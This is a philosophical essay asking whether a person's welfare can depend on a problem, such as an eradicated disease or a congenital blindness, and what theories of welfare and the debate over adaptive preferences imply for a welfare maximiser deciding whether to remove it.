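# Can a person's welfare depend on a problem, and should a welfare maximiser then solve it?

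## What it means for welfare to depend on a problem

Philosophers use "welfare", or "well-being", for how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Most attempts to raise welfare remove something bad, such as when doctors treat an illness, governments relieve poverty or charities feed the hungry. But some people have built a career, friendships, skills or a sense of purpose around a problem that others want to solve. They may be worse off once it is gone, either temporarily or permanently. If so, anyone who aims to maximise welfare has to count their loss as well as the benefits of solving the problem.

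Two invented cases illustrate the question. Owen, a 54-year-old relief worker, has spent twenty-eight years fighting a parasitic disease that people catch from dirty water. The last patients live in a single district, and within about a year there will be none. His closest friends are colleagues from the campaign, he learned two languages for it, and the skill he is proudest of, tracing an outbreak back to one well, has little use elsewhere. Beth is forty-five and has been blind since infancy. She teaches braille, met her husband through a walking club for blind people, and gets around her town without much thought. A surgeon tells her that an operation could probably give her sight.

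### Bad in one respect, harmful to remove

A problem, as used here, is a condition that is bad for someone in at least one respect and that somebody could remove. The disease hurts the people who catch it. Blindness keeps Beth from driving and from seeing her husband's face. The definition is deliberately weak, so that it doesn't answer the question under investigation. For the same reason, Stephen Campbell, Joseph Stramondo and David Wasserman refuse to define disability as something harmful in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026). Even the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who argues that physical disability is a "mere difference" and does not in itself make a life go worse, could accept that many disabilities are problems in this sense. According to Campbell and Stramondo's review of her book *The Minority Body* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (2016),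 she allows that disabilities have some bad effects and that society is not to blame for all of them.

Something can be bad in one respect and good on the whole. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh gives the example of a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. With the goal and the bonus pay, she may be better off overall despite the injury. Philosophers call the injury a *pro tanto* harm, meaning a harm in one respect, and use "overall harm" for what leaves someone worse off on balance. Conversely, removing a problem can be good in the respect in which the problem was bad and still leave the person worse off overall.

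Calling someone "worse off" requires a comparison. *Harm* (Hanna 2015) defends the counterfactual comparative account of harm against two objections. On this account, an event harms someone overall if that person would have been better off had it not happened. The test compares how the person actually fares with how they fare in the closest possible world without the event, meaning the one that otherwise differs least from ours. Comparative harm is harm in this sense. What would have happened without the event need not resemble the past. If Owen's donors were about to close the programme anyway, he would have lost his post even if the disease had continued, so that loss is not a comparative harm from the end of the disease, however much he misses the post.

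It sounds odd to say that the end of a disease harms anybody. Hanna has a plausible explanation for such reactions, which is that people are more willing to call an act harmful when they think it is wrong or badly intended. They may also hesitate to call an act harmful when they admire it. The comparative account covers only what makes an event harmful, not how strong a reason anyone has to avoid it. Even if Owen loses a great deal by the eradication, it does not follow that anyone should delay it, even briefly.

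A more awkward difficulty is that the comparison may have no definite answer. *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* argues that in most ordinary cases it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off without the harm. Even if that claim is too strong, it is hard to know how Owen's life would have gone if the disease had persisted. He might have burned out, married a colleague, or caught the disease himself. In practice, we can only judge what was likely.

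With that reservation, a person's welfare depends on a problem when it would be lower, for a time or for good, if the problem went away. Whether the person still gains overall depends on how long the drop lasts and how long they live afterwards. Suppose, using made-up figures, that each year of Beth's life scores 6 out of 10 if she stays blind. After the operation her score drops to 3 for two years and then settles at 7. She loses 6 points over those two years and then regains one a year, so she breaks even eight years after surgery. If she had only five years to live, the operation would leave her 3 points down. If her score settled at 5, she would never make up the loss. The arithmetic assumes that the scores for each year can be added up, which some philosophers deny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, it is an open dispute whether a life that starts badly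 and improves is better than one with the same total that gets worse.

### Causes, parts and transitions

Much of what Owen stands to lose came to him because of the disease but could have come from elsewhere. The campaign gave him friends, a salary and a reason to get up, and a school or a fishing fleet might have given him these too. This is causal dependence, in which the problem produces a good that a person could in principle get another way. Anything else that would supply the good is a substitute. Wasserman and Adrienne Asch have argued that goods such as friendship, knowledge and achievement come in many forms, so someone who loses access to one form can usually turn to another. They argued this to show that a disability need not lower welfare, but the argument applies equally to losing a disability or a campaign.

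But it has a limit, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disability discusses as "welfare security". A person with fewer routes to a good needs more effort or luck to reach it, and has fewer alternatives if one route closes. Owen's friendships, income and pride all depend on a single problem. Each may have a substitute, but at fifty-four he may find it hard to replace them all at once.

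Other goods depend on the problem constitutively, meaning that the problem is part of the good. Nobody can trace an outbreak where there is none, or overcome a difficulty that was never difficult. No substitute can supply exactly the same good without the problem. Campbell and Stramondo's review separates three ways in which a condition can be bad for someone: in itself, as part of a larger whole that is bad, or through its effects. The same distinctions apply to goods. The disease has no value in itself, but Owen's skilled fight against it may be a valuable whole of which the disease is a necessary part. The end of the disease is then itself the end of the fight, rather than a cause of the fight ending later. In *Explaining Harm* (2022), Pitcovski ultimately rejects the comparative account but grants that it handles cases like this, where an event constitutes a harm rather than causing one.

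Whether Owen loses something of value when the disease is eradicated depends on what the valuable whole is. If it is the achievement of ridding the world of the disease, eradication completes it, and Owen loses nothing of that kind when the last patient recovers. If it is the activity of fighting the disease, eradication ends it.

People also make constitutive claims too readily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being points out that my welfare can depend on yours without consisting of it. So even if Aristotle was right that a friend's welfare is closely bound up with my own, it need not be part of mine. Similarly, the suffering of Owen's patients is not part of his welfare; at most, his work in relieving it is. Beth's case has clearer examples of constitutive dependence. *Disability, Transition Costs, and the Things That Really Matter* (Ness and Barclay, 2023) cites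 the blogger Holly Tuke, who lists among the things she likes about being blind her membership of a community, reading braille, having a guide dog, and never judging people by their looks. A sighted person can learn braille and try to ignore looks, but cannot have the freedom of never seeing them.

A transition cost is welfare that a person loses while adjusting to a large change. Ness and Barclay trace such costs to "high-impact" traits, those that shape whom one meets, what work one does and how one gets around. Losing or acquiring such a trait means giving up a way of living or learning a new one. This takes effort whether the new life turns out better, worse or much the same, so moving country or leaving prison can be hard even on people who gain by it. Ness and Barclay conclude that removing a disability can have transition costs, just as causing one can.

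The good things in the new life also tend to come late, partly because people's attention stays for a while on what they have lost and partly because many of these goods require skills that take time to learn. Beth, for example, would have to learn to see. Ness and Barclay cite a 1994 study that followed 17 people for four and a half years after a spinal cord injury. Six coped well after struggling at first, five reported a high quality of life throughout, four reported a low one throughout, and two reported an unstable one. The participants generally found the first seven months the hardest. The sample is very small, and these people had acquired a disability rather than lost one, but the range of outcomes is a reason not to assume that every adjustment ends in recovery.

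### This problem or any problem, one's own or other people's

Suppose that a month after the eradication another agency hires Owen to fight a different parasite. If within a year he is as content and absorbed as ever, then he needed some problem, but not the first disease in particular. If the new work doesn't engage him because he had devoted his life to fighting the first disease in those villages, then he needed that particular problem. Constitutive dependence is compatible with either case, since tracing outbreaks requires a disease, but any disease that spreads through wells might do.

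His reluctance to move on would not prove that his welfare was at stake, either. Ness and Barclay describe "special connections", in which we stay committed to particular people, projects or ways of life even when they no longer add to our welfare. A parent, for example, does not exchange a child for one who would bring more joy. If Owen is attached to the old campaign in this way, he may have a reason to stay loyal to it that has nothing to do with being better off, and someone who cares only about welfare will have trouble accounting for that reason.

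Beth is blind herself, so the operation's benefits and harms both fall on her, and she can weigh one against the other. Owen does not have the disease he benefits from. For him to keep that benefit, other people would have to stay ill, and his gain does not compensate them for their suffering. This matters a great deal to how a welfare maximiser should weigh his loss, but not to whether the loss is real.

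### Theories of welfare

Whether Owen or Beth would be worse off depends in part on what welfare is. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) divides theories of welfare into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. This is the usual division, and it goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their duration and intensity, and John Stuart Mill added that some, such as reading Shakespeare, are of a higher quality. For a hedonist, a problem affects welfare only through the experiences it causes. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which could give its users any experiences without their being able to tell that these were false. It could give Owen the experience of an endless epidemic with an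 endless series of cures. Many people would refuse to plug in, and they take this to show that welfare depends on something besides experience.

According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she wants. The desired thing must really happen, so a hallucinated cure gives Owen nothing he wanted. Parfit describes a case that challenges simple versions, which add up satisfied desires. A drug gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving for itself every morning, and the supply is free and certain. Someone who starts taking it will satisfy one more strong desire every day, but hardly anyone thinks this makes the person's life better. A problem can act rather like the drug, by creating desires and giving a person the chance to fulfil them. Theorists have responded by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or by counting only the desires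 a person would have if fully informed.

Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Typical lists include knowledge, achievement, friendship, autonomy and happiness. Critics find this élitist, and some theorists partly concede the point by counting a good only when the person also enjoys or wants it. How broadly a list is worded can matter as much as what is on it. Martha Nussbaum at first included the use of the five senses among the capabilities a flourishing life requires, which excluded Beth. Since about 2000 she has written of being able to use the senses, a requirement Beth meets.

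Desire theories are further complicated by adaptive preferences, which are preferences shaped by the limits of a person's circumstances. Aesop's fox, for example, decided that the grapes he could not reach were sour. Welfare maximisation is the aim of producing the greatest total welfare, counting everyone affected. Standard utilitarians hold that morality requires nothing else.

### What could count as evidence

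Arguments, including thought experiments, can show whether constitutive dependence makes sense and what each theory of welfare implies about it. Unlike a study, a thought experiment can remove every problem at once and supply every substitute, but it cannot show how many people are like Owen.

Clinical follow-up comes closest to Beth's situation because it records what happened to people after doctors removed a long-standing condition. These records can show whether welfare dipped and whether it recovered. They rarely show how the same patients would have fared untreated, which is the comparison the definition of harm requires. Patients who accept an operation may also differ from those who decline it.

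Surveys reach many more people, and they show how poorly outsiders guess. *Disability and Well-Being*, an entry for the International Encyclopaedia of Ethics, cites a 1978 study in which dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the general public put it at 0.32. The gap could mean that the public overrates how bad dialysis is, that the patients had lowered their expectations, or both. Neither number measures how the patients' quality of life would change if their kidneys recovered. Asking people who have lost a disability does not fully solve this, because they too tend to underrate the lives of those who still have one. If they underrate their own former lives in the same way, their reports will make the cure look better than it was.

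Experimenters, unlike the others, can assign people at random to an easy task or a hard one, or to idleness or work, and so find out whether the difficulty itself made the difference. But the problems they may ethically assign are small and last minutes or days, so applying their results to twenty-eight years of Owen's life requires a further argument.

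## What the theories of welfare imply when a problem is removed

House fires generally make people worse off, but only by causing other things that are bad for them more directly. Heathwood uses this example in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* to distinguish the causes of a bad life from what its badness consists in. Theories of welfare are about what a good or bad life consists in, so whether a problem can be part of a good, or can only cause one, depends on what a theory counts as good in itself.

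### Hedonism

For a hedonist, the parasitic disease can add to Owen's welfare only by causing him pleasure, so his dependence on it is causal. If a job with a fishing fleet would eventually please him as much as the campaign did, he loses only the pleasure he misses while he adjusts. The substitute doesn't have to be another problem, so gardening would do if he enjoyed it enough. Likewise, if Beth comes to enjoy seeing as much as she enjoyed her life as a blind woman, she has no lasting loss of welfare.

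Such a substitute may be hard to find deliberately. Dietz's *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism* discusses the idea that people who want only pleasure for its own sake can fail to get it. Owen enjoyed the campaign partly because he cared about the patients. If he takes up gardening only to replace that enjoyment, he may not care enough about gardens to enjoy them. His loss could then last longer, but it would still be causal.

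Some hedonists have a broader view of which experiences are good. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes "Preference-Hedonism", on which one experience is better than another if the person prefers it. Near the end of his life Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confused and euphoric, and a preference-hedonist can agree that he was better off that way. Owen might similarly be better off anxious and sleepless during an outbreak than comfortable at home. But on this view only the experience counts, so Nozick's experience machine would serve him equally well without anyone being ill.

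The facts do matter on Fred Feldman's "truth-adjusted" hedonism, a variant described in Bradley's *A paradox for some theories of welfare* (2006). On this view, a pleasure is worth more if the person takes it in something true. In Bradley's illustrative figures, a pleasure of strength 10 is worth 20 if its object is real and 10 if it isn't. Owen's pleasure in stopping a real outbreak is then worth twice as much as the same pleasure in a simulated one, partly because the disease is real. But an equally strong pleasure in a real garden is also worth 20, so Owen can be just as well off without a problem to solve.

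### Three desires about one problem

On a desire theory, much more depends on what Owen wants. He may want the disease to end, whoever ends it. He may also want to be among those who end it. And he may want to go on fighting it. If his team treats the last patient, he gets the end of the disease and his part in ending it, but he can't fight it any more. If a vaccine developed elsewhere ends the disease first, only the first of these desires is satisfied.

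*The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood, 2005) sets out a simple desire theory on which a person's welfare is the total strength of their satisfied desires minus the total strength of their frustrated ones. The table applies this theory to Owen in the first months after the disease ends, using invented strengths. It counts a desire as frustrated for as long as it remains unfulfilled.

| What Owen wants | Strength | The disease continues | His team ends it | A vaccine from elsewhere ends it |
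|---|---|---|---|---|
| The disease to end | 8 | −8 | +8 | +8 |
| To be among those who end it | 5 | −5 | +5 | −5 |
| To go on fighting it | 6 | +6 | −6 | −6 |
| Total | | −7 | +7 | −3 |
| Total, leaving out the wish for the disease to end | | +1 | −1 | −11 |

If all three desires count, Owen gains from eradication even when he has no part in it. But there is an argument for leaving out his wish for the disease to end. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit's knowing. It is implausible that this makes Parfit's own life go better. *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* (Barrett 2025) raises the same difficulty, that people want many things that have little to do with them. Parfit's remedy, the Success Theory, is to count only desires about one's own life. Owen's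 wishes to be among those who end the disease and to keep fighting are both about his own life. If his wish for the disease to end is not, the last row applies, and eradication leaves him worse off even when his own team achieves it.

That restriction may be too strict. Heathwood points out in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* that a sports fan's wish for the team to win isn't about the fan's own life, yet a victory seems to be a good thing in that life. After twenty-eight years, Owen's wish to see the disease gone looks more like the fan's wish than like a passing sympathy for a stranger. If so, the fuller total is more accurate, and he gains.

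The table is also based on the assumption that Owen wants each thing for its own sake. Desire theorists generally ignore desires for mere means. In Heathwood's example, someone wants to turn on a CD player only to hear a band, so only the desire to hear the band counts. If Owen wants to fight the disease only for the company of his colleagues, new colleagues would be a complete substitute and his dependence is causal, but if he wants the fight for its own sake, the disease is part of what he wants and his dependence is constitutive. Another parasite could then replace this one if he wants to fight parasites in general, but not if he wants to fight only this one.

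Desires also change. If Owen's wish to keep fighting fades after a year, the −6 disappears. Even the narrower total for his team's victory then rises to +5, which is more than the +1 he would have had if the disease had continued. This assumes that we judge each possible life by the desires Owen would have in it. Parfit defends that method with the example of choosing between a party and an evening at home reading *King Lear*. He stays at home and is glad, but he might have been equally glad to have gone to the party. If we judged both evenings only by the preferences he has in the one he actually chose, whichever he chose would turn out to be better.

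Heathwood accepts both the method and an awkward result of it. He imagines being offered a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to him now, and a drug that will make him want them all. He thinks he would be better off accepting, but says he would refuse anyway and does not think that would be irrational. Owen, too, could reasonably dread a future in which he no longer cares about the campaign, even if that future would be good for him. There is a separate dispute, about adaptive preferences, over whether Owen's desires should count in full when the disease shaped them.

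### Wanting to be badly off

Some people may want a problem because it is bad for them. Heathwood discusses a man who feels so guilty about past crimes that he punishes himself by taking an arduous, boring and insignificant job, which makes him miserable. If getting what we want is good for us, a friend who found him a better job may seem to harm him.

Heathwood replies that being bored involves wanting to do something else, so the man's days are full of frustrated desires. His satisfied wish to be badly off adds to his welfare, but it must add less than those frustrations take away, or he wouldn't be badly off. The reply also answers the worry about the friend. If the better job stops the man from being badly off, he is better off, even though his wish is now frustrated. If he remains badly off in the better job, his wish is still satisfied. Either way, the wish gives the friend no welfare-based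 reason to leave him where he is.

In some cases, though, the simple desire theory has no consistent answer. Bradley imagines that Epimenides has just two desires. He wants an apple, with strength 5, and doesn't get one. He also wants his life to go badly, with strength 10.

1. The missing apple alone gives him a score of −5.
2. Suppose his life goes badly. Then his wish for a bad life is satisfied, which adds 10 and brings his score to +5. So his life goes well.
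3. Suppose instead that his life doesn't go badly. Then the wish is frustrated, which subtracts 10 and brings his score to −15. So his life goes badly.
4. Each supposition leads to its opposite, so on this theory his life goes well if and only if it doesn't.

Simple hedonism avoids the paradox because the value of a pleasure doesn't depend on whether its object is real. The paradox still arises for theories that count achievement as part of welfare, since someone could make it their project to have a bad life.

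Heathwood argues that everyone faces this kind of paradox, whatever their theory of welfare. If someone wants most of their desires to be frustrated, that desire can also be satisfied if and only if it isn't. He expects any solution to the puzzle about desires to solve the one about welfare. Bradley disagrees, because wanting a bad life seems coherent unless one assumes that welfare consists in satisfied desires.

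Another way to avoid the paradox is to stop counting the desires that produce it. A wish to be badly off might be excluded as unworthy, but Bradley describes Jeff, who has done terrible things and whose sense of justice makes him want his own life to go badly, and that wish may be to his credit. Desires about one's own desires might also be excluded, but a smoker who wants to lose her craving does seem better off when she loses it. Excluding desires about one's life as a whole doesn't help, because Bradley constructs a paradox from a two-day life in which a man's only desire on Tuesday is that Wednesday not go well, and his only desire on Wednesday is that Tuesday go well.

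One could also deny that anyone in Epimenides' position can want to be badly off. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, makes the best case he can for this view but rejects it. On one account, to want something is to be disposed to bring about certain outcomes rather than others, and in this case we can't consistently say which outcomes those are. But Skow finds it hard to tell a self-loathing man in a bar that he doesn't want what he says he wants. The same contradiction follows if A's only desire is that B be well off and B's only desire is that A be badly off, and it is even harder to believe that two people couldn't have those desires.

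Skow's own solution is to let desires be satisfied by degrees. Suppose that welfare at any moment runs from −40 to +40, and that the wish to be badly off is fully satisfied at −40, fully frustrated at +40 and neither at 0. At a welfare score of W, it is then satisfied to degree −W/40. Epimenides' score has to equal −5 for the apple plus ten times that degree:

W = −5 + 10 × (−W/40)

The only solution is W = −4. He is badly off, and his wish is satisfied to degree 0.1, which adds one point to the −5. Skow shows that the limits of −40 and +40 aren't essential, so long as the degree of satisfaction changes continuously with welfare. The drawback is that nobody can have a "sharp cut-off" wish, which would be completely satisfied at any welfare below zero and not satisfied at all at any other level. Skow also has no general account of how far a near miss satisfies a desire, for example how far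 a time of 3:01 satisfies the desire to run a marathon in three hours.

*A new paradox for well-being subjectivism* considers theories on which welfare depends on what people judge to be good for them, rather than on what they want. These theories avoid Epimenides' paradox if the judgements have to be coherent, since it is incoherent to judge that it would be good for you if your life went badly for you. But they face a related paradox. Pythagoras judges that it would be good for him if fewer than ten of his judgements about his own good came true, and nine others already have. If this one also comes true, ten have come true, so it doesn't. If it doesn't come true, only nine have, so it does.

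Skow's solution seems the most promising of these because it doesn't deny that people have the desires they appear to have. It also gives no reason to keep a problem for the sake of someone who wants to suffer. If Epimenides gets his apple, his score rises from −4 to +4.

### Creating a need in order to satisfy it

If Owen misses the fight, someone might propose giving him a new one. A case of Parfit's counts against creating a need merely to satisfy it. Someone injects you with a drug that makes you crave another injection every morning. The craving and the injections are neither pleasant nor painful, though the craving becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You would rather not be addicted, but that preference is weaker than your daily cravings, so a theory that adds up all satisfied desires implies that the addiction makes you better off.

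To avoid this conclusion, Parfit considers ignoring desires that people would prefer not to have. But someone in agony has a strong desire for it to stop and would prefer not to have that desire. If we ignored that desire, we would have to say that agony isn't bad for people. Parfit instead suggests counting only "global" preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would globally prefer not to be addicted, so counting only global preferences avoids the conclusion.

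Heathwood isn't convinced, because he finds it hard to imagine someone strongly wanting an injection, knowing they are getting it and still wanting it as it happens, without feeling any pleasure. Parfit's own view that the experiences we want are pleasant seems to rule this out. If the injections are pleasant and harmless, they resemble the coffee that many people crave and get every morning, and few would call that an addiction or a misfortune. Heathwood also finds it unclear which preferences are global, since you could also consider this morning's injection as a whole.

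These objections weaken the case against giving people harmless needs that they enjoy satisfying. But the coffee drinker seems to benefit because coffee is pleasant, not because satisfying a need is good in itself. An official who released a new parasite to keep Owen busy could defend the plan only by citing Owen's enjoyment or some other good, and would have to weigh the patients' suffering against that good.

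The case is less informative about someone who already has the craving. An addict whose supplies run out is in pain, and Owen may be in a similar position after the eradication. But Parfit's global version limits what we can infer from this similarity. If Owen, looking back over his life, would rather the disease had ended ten years earlier, then that preference counts and his daily wish to be fighting it doesn't. If he wants above all to spend his life on this campaign, its end frustrates the preference that matters most.

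### Achievement needs difficulty

Many objective-list theorists count achievement as a good. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises the account in her book *Achievement* (2015), on which an achievement is a difficult process that someone carries out competently and that ends in a product. Reaching the summit of Everest is an achievement if one climbs there, but not if one takes a helicopter. Tying his shoelaces is an achievement for Jim, who has one arm, because he finds it very difficult. Learning to drive is an achievement, but an ordinary drive by someone who already knows how is not.

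People usually avoid difficulty, but Bradford (2012), in *The Value of Achievements*, explains its value through perfectionism, the view that it is good in itself to exercise characteristically human capacities. She argues that the will is one of these capacities, and that we exercise it whenever we do something difficult. On this view, difficulty is part of what makes something an achievement. But it doesn't follow that Beth would lose an achievement by gaining her sight. Learning to get around town without seeing was difficult, but she now does it without much thought, and learning to see would be a new achievement.

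The account also gives no one a reason to keep a bad problem. Bradford's examples include winning at chess, baking a soufflé and cultivating a bonsai tree, none of which requires anyone to be ill or deprived. She also considers the objection that if difficulty is valuable, we should all wash our clothes on a washboard. She replies partly that people do choose difficulty for its own sake, as when they bake bread they could buy more easily. But obligations and more valuable achievements usually give us stronger reasons to do something else, so we have no reason to make our lives harder at every opportunity.

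Owen might object that ending a disease is worth more than winning at chess. Bradford agrees that a valuable product, such as a cure, adds to the value of an achievement. But a cure is valuable only because the disease is bad. If someone kept the disease going so that Owen could treat it, patients would suffer so that he could relieve their suffering. The value of the relief can't justify that, since without the disease nobody would need relief.

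Misfortune is a harder case for Bradford. Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, discusses Bradford's example of two novelists who write equally good books. Smith has the usual frustrations, while Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog, struggles with his mental health and finds the writing agonising. Bradford judges Jones's achievement to be greater. This implies that his misfortunes added something good to his life, though it doesn't make him better off than Smith, because his other losses count as well.

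Hirji objects with an example adapted from Virginia Woolf. William and his sister Judith are equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England. William gets schooling and freedom and writes classics, while Judith is given housework, forced to marry, and writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper. If Judith struggled more than William, then on Bradford's account her achievement has more of the value essential to achievement. Her achievement would even have had less of that value if she had faced fewer obstacles and written much better poems. Bradford could answer that William's poems have further value, and that Judith's determination is remarkable. But Hirji argues that it matters where the difficulty comes from, which Bradford's account leaves out. Finding the right words is part of writing poetry. Judith's struggle to find a spare hour between chores is not part of it, and keeps her from the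 achievement she was capable of.

The objection seems right, and it narrows what a person can lose when a problem goes away. Tracing an outbreak to one well is a difficulty that belongs to Owen's work, but washed-out roads and late funding only get in its way, so he would lose nothing worth having if they were removed. Hirji proposes that an achievement tests the limit of some human capacity, which need not be the will, and that it may even be effortless for a highly skilled person. On that view, Owen loses less when the disease ends if he can use his languages and his eye for evidence elsewhere.

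### Resistance and character

Bernard Reginster, in *The Affirmation of Life* (2006), gives difficulty a larger role. On his reading of Nietzsche, the will to power is a desire to overcome resistance in pursuing some other goal. It depends on that other goal because a person meets no resistance unless they are trying to do something. It also can't be permanently satisfied, because a person who overcomes one obstacle then needs another. On this view, Owen needs the disease to be hard to defeat, and he also needs to defeat it. Keeping it alive on purpose wouldn't help him, because he would be protecting the obstacle instead of overcoming it. Once the disease is eradicated, he needs a new and perhaps harder task.

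A desire that returns every time one satisfies it looks much like the craving for Parfit's drug. Even if Nietzsche was right that people want resistance, wanting it and getting it may be no better for them than never having wanted it. A defender of Nietzsche can reply that many people, unlike the addict, look at a life of striving as a whole and are glad to have it. But that reply relies on those people's global preferences, so people who would prefer a quiet life have no reason to accept it.

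Lists of goods often include moral character as well, and John Hick argued in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966) that character needs real hardship. He was trying to explain why a good God would allow suffering, and he claimed that virtues people develop by facing temptation and danger are worth more than virtues they might have had from the start. In a world where nobody could come to harm, people would have no occasion for courage or for care of the suffering.

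But hardship often destroys people instead of improving them. Some of Owen's patients die as small children, before they can develop any virtue through their illness, and if the disease has made Owen patient and brave, he gained those virtues through their suffering and deaths. Hick acknowledged that much suffering seems excessive. He suggested that people feel deep compassion only because suffering so often appears undeserved and pointless, and he believed that God would complete everyone's development after death. Unless that is true, nothing makes up for what the children lost. Hick's argument also wouldn't justify prolonging the disease, because a compassionate person tries to end suffering.

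### A particular problem, or any difficulty

Of the three families of theories, only desire theories can make someone's welfare depend constitutively on a particular problem. They do so when the person wants that very struggle for its own sake, and only while the desire lasts. On Parfit's global version, the person must also want it as part of a whole life.

Objective-list theories that include achievement allow welfare to depend constitutively on difficulty in general. Owen's victory over this disease couldn't have been a victory over anything else, but the good on the list is achievement, and another difficult task can provide as much of it. If Hick is right, character also requires real hardship, but not any particular hardship. Simple hedonism doesn't allow welfare to depend constitutively on a particular problem or on difficulty in general.

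Mixed theories, which count an item on the list only if the person also wants it, can make welfare depend on a particular problem again. If the only achievement Owen wants is the defeat of this disease, chess, bonsai trees and even the next parasite will add nothing to his welfare until he comes to care about them.

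## Whether an adaptive preference for keeping a problem should count

Suppose Beth declines the operation. Her sister suspects that Beth has come to accept her blindness over forty-five years and no longer knows what she is missing. In philosophers' terms, the sister thinks Beth's preference is adaptive, and so a poor guide to what would be good for her.

How much this matters depends on the theory of welfare. On a desire theory, discounting Beth's preference changes what counts as good for her. For a hedonist, her preference is only evidence of how much she would enjoy each life, and her sister is questioning that evidence.

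### The fox and the grapes

Most of the debate goes back to Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), which uses the fable of the fox to criticise utilitarianism. A utilitarian who aims only to satisfy people's wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them. If people stop wanting something because they are denied it, the fact that they don't want it is a poor reason to deny it to them.

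Jessica Begon's *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* explains that Elster counted a preference shaped by a person's options as adaptive only if it formed unconsciously, or "behind our backs". A fox who realised that he couldn't reach the grapes, and deliberately trained himself to like a sweeter fruit on a lower branch, would instead be planning his own character. Like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes are sour, he ends up wanting what he can get, but he knows why he changed and can still admit that the grapes are probably delicious.

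Beth differs from the first fox in two ways. First, she has been blind since infancy, so as far as she knows, she never gave up a wish to see. Elster's account covers preferences that people form under a limit as well as those they change, but Beth has no earlier preference that her sister could call the real one. Second, the surgeon can now offer her sight. If someone handed the fox the grapes and he still refused, it would be harder to maintain that he refuses only because he can't have them. Even so, Beth may have tastes that formed while sight was impossible and that persist now that it is possible.

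### Being content with very little

The economist Amartya Sen used similar cases to argue against measuring welfare by satisfaction. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) describes one of them. In 1944, after the Bengal famine, only 2.5% of widows in India reported that their health was "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of widowers. Yet the widows were more malnourished and had more of the illnesses that come with malnutrition. According to Sen, women complained less because they were used to less food and worse health. A government that sent doctors wherever people were dissatisfied would have treated the men first.

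The figures are better evidence of what the widows complained about than of what they wanted, because the widows were describing their health, not choosing between being well and being ill. A widow could call her health good by the standards of the women around her and still be glad to see a doctor. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon makes the related general point that what people choose, how satisfied they say they are, and what they say they would want in other circumstances are separate pieces of information, and one may be reliable when another isn't. So Sen's example is a good reason not to treat reported satisfaction as a measure of need, but it doesn't show that the widows wanted to be ill.

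Some of Sen's other examples don't fit Elster's account. He wrote of beggars without hope, housewives under their husbands' control and people long out of work, who enjoy small mercies and suppress their suffering to keep going. Begon points out that many of them know they are suffering and work hard not to dwell on it, so they aren't fooling themselves as the fox is.

Martha Nussbaum judged preferences by whether people should want what they want, rather than by how they came to want it. Many children dream of being the world's best opera singer or basketball player and later drop the dream without ever deciding to, and nobody distrusts their adult ambitions for that reason. She also discusses educational videos that SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women in India, used to encourage women to think more widely about their options. Videos that taught women to hide indoors and accept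 beatings would also have changed preferences, but nobody would have called that progress. Her version of the capability approach, which judges a society by what its members are able to do and be, counts an unreflective habit of wanting a central capability but not an equally unreflective habit of not wanting one.

### Testing Beth's refusal

These writers suggest three tests for discounting a preference: how it arose, whether the person holds it autonomously, and whether its object is bad.

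Beth's preference looks suspect because she didn't choose most of the tastes behind it, but her sister didn't choose to like seeing either. If we rejected every preference with unnoticed origins, very few would be left. A narrower test is whether the preference fits with the person's other beliefs and wants. The fox fails this test because he likes sweet fruit and has no evidence that these grapes are sour. Beth would fail if she claimed that seeing is no use to anyone but often wished she could drive. She would pass if she said that driving would be handy but that she still prefers the life she has.

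Autonomy means having real options and adequate information, and being free from pressure. Begon compares someone who enters a religious order after having had other choices with a woman in a patriarchal society who wants equally few comforts. Only the woman's preference seems suspect. Beth has a job and a husband, and a surgeon will operate if she agrees. Her refusal would be less autonomous if she feared that the walking club would drop her, or if she badly misunderstood the risks. She doesn't know what it is like to see, and she can't find out before deciding. If that ignorance made her refusal less than fully autonomous, it would also make her consent less than fully autonomous.

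The last test depends on whether blindness is bad for Beth. It is bad in some respects, but so are most things that people sensibly choose, including having children and taking mountain holidays. To discount her preference, her sister would have to show that Beth's life will go worse overall if she stays blind, which is what they disagree about. Nussbaum's list doesn't settle the disagreement, because it no longer requires the use of all five senses. Begon agrees that it shouldn't require this, and cites a deafblind writer who found power and beauty in a world of touch and told sighted readers that they missed much of it. She also sees a danger that Nussbaum's test is circular. The list is supposed to rest on agreement among people with reliable preferences, but a preference counts as reliable only if it favours what is on the list.

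### Good reasons to adapt

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many supposed cases of sour grapes are rational. He presumes that people have some reason to pursue what they prefer, even when their options shaped the preference. The presumption fails if they wouldn't endorse the preference on reflection. Bruckner also separates changes of taste from false beliefs. A fox who stops liking tart fruit has made no mistake about the grapes, unlike one who believes that ripe grapes are unripe. So if Beth still stands by her refusal on reflection, she has a reason to refuse.

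A critic might reply that people can endorse very low ambitions and waste their lives, but Bruckner doesn't accept that a person's talents determine which desires are worth having. He admits that he has no full account of how much reflection is enough. People can endorse inconsistent preferences after thinking about them, but hardly anyone would qualify if they needed full information about every alternative. In Beth's case, a reasonable standard might be that she has spoken to people who had the operation, including some who regret it.

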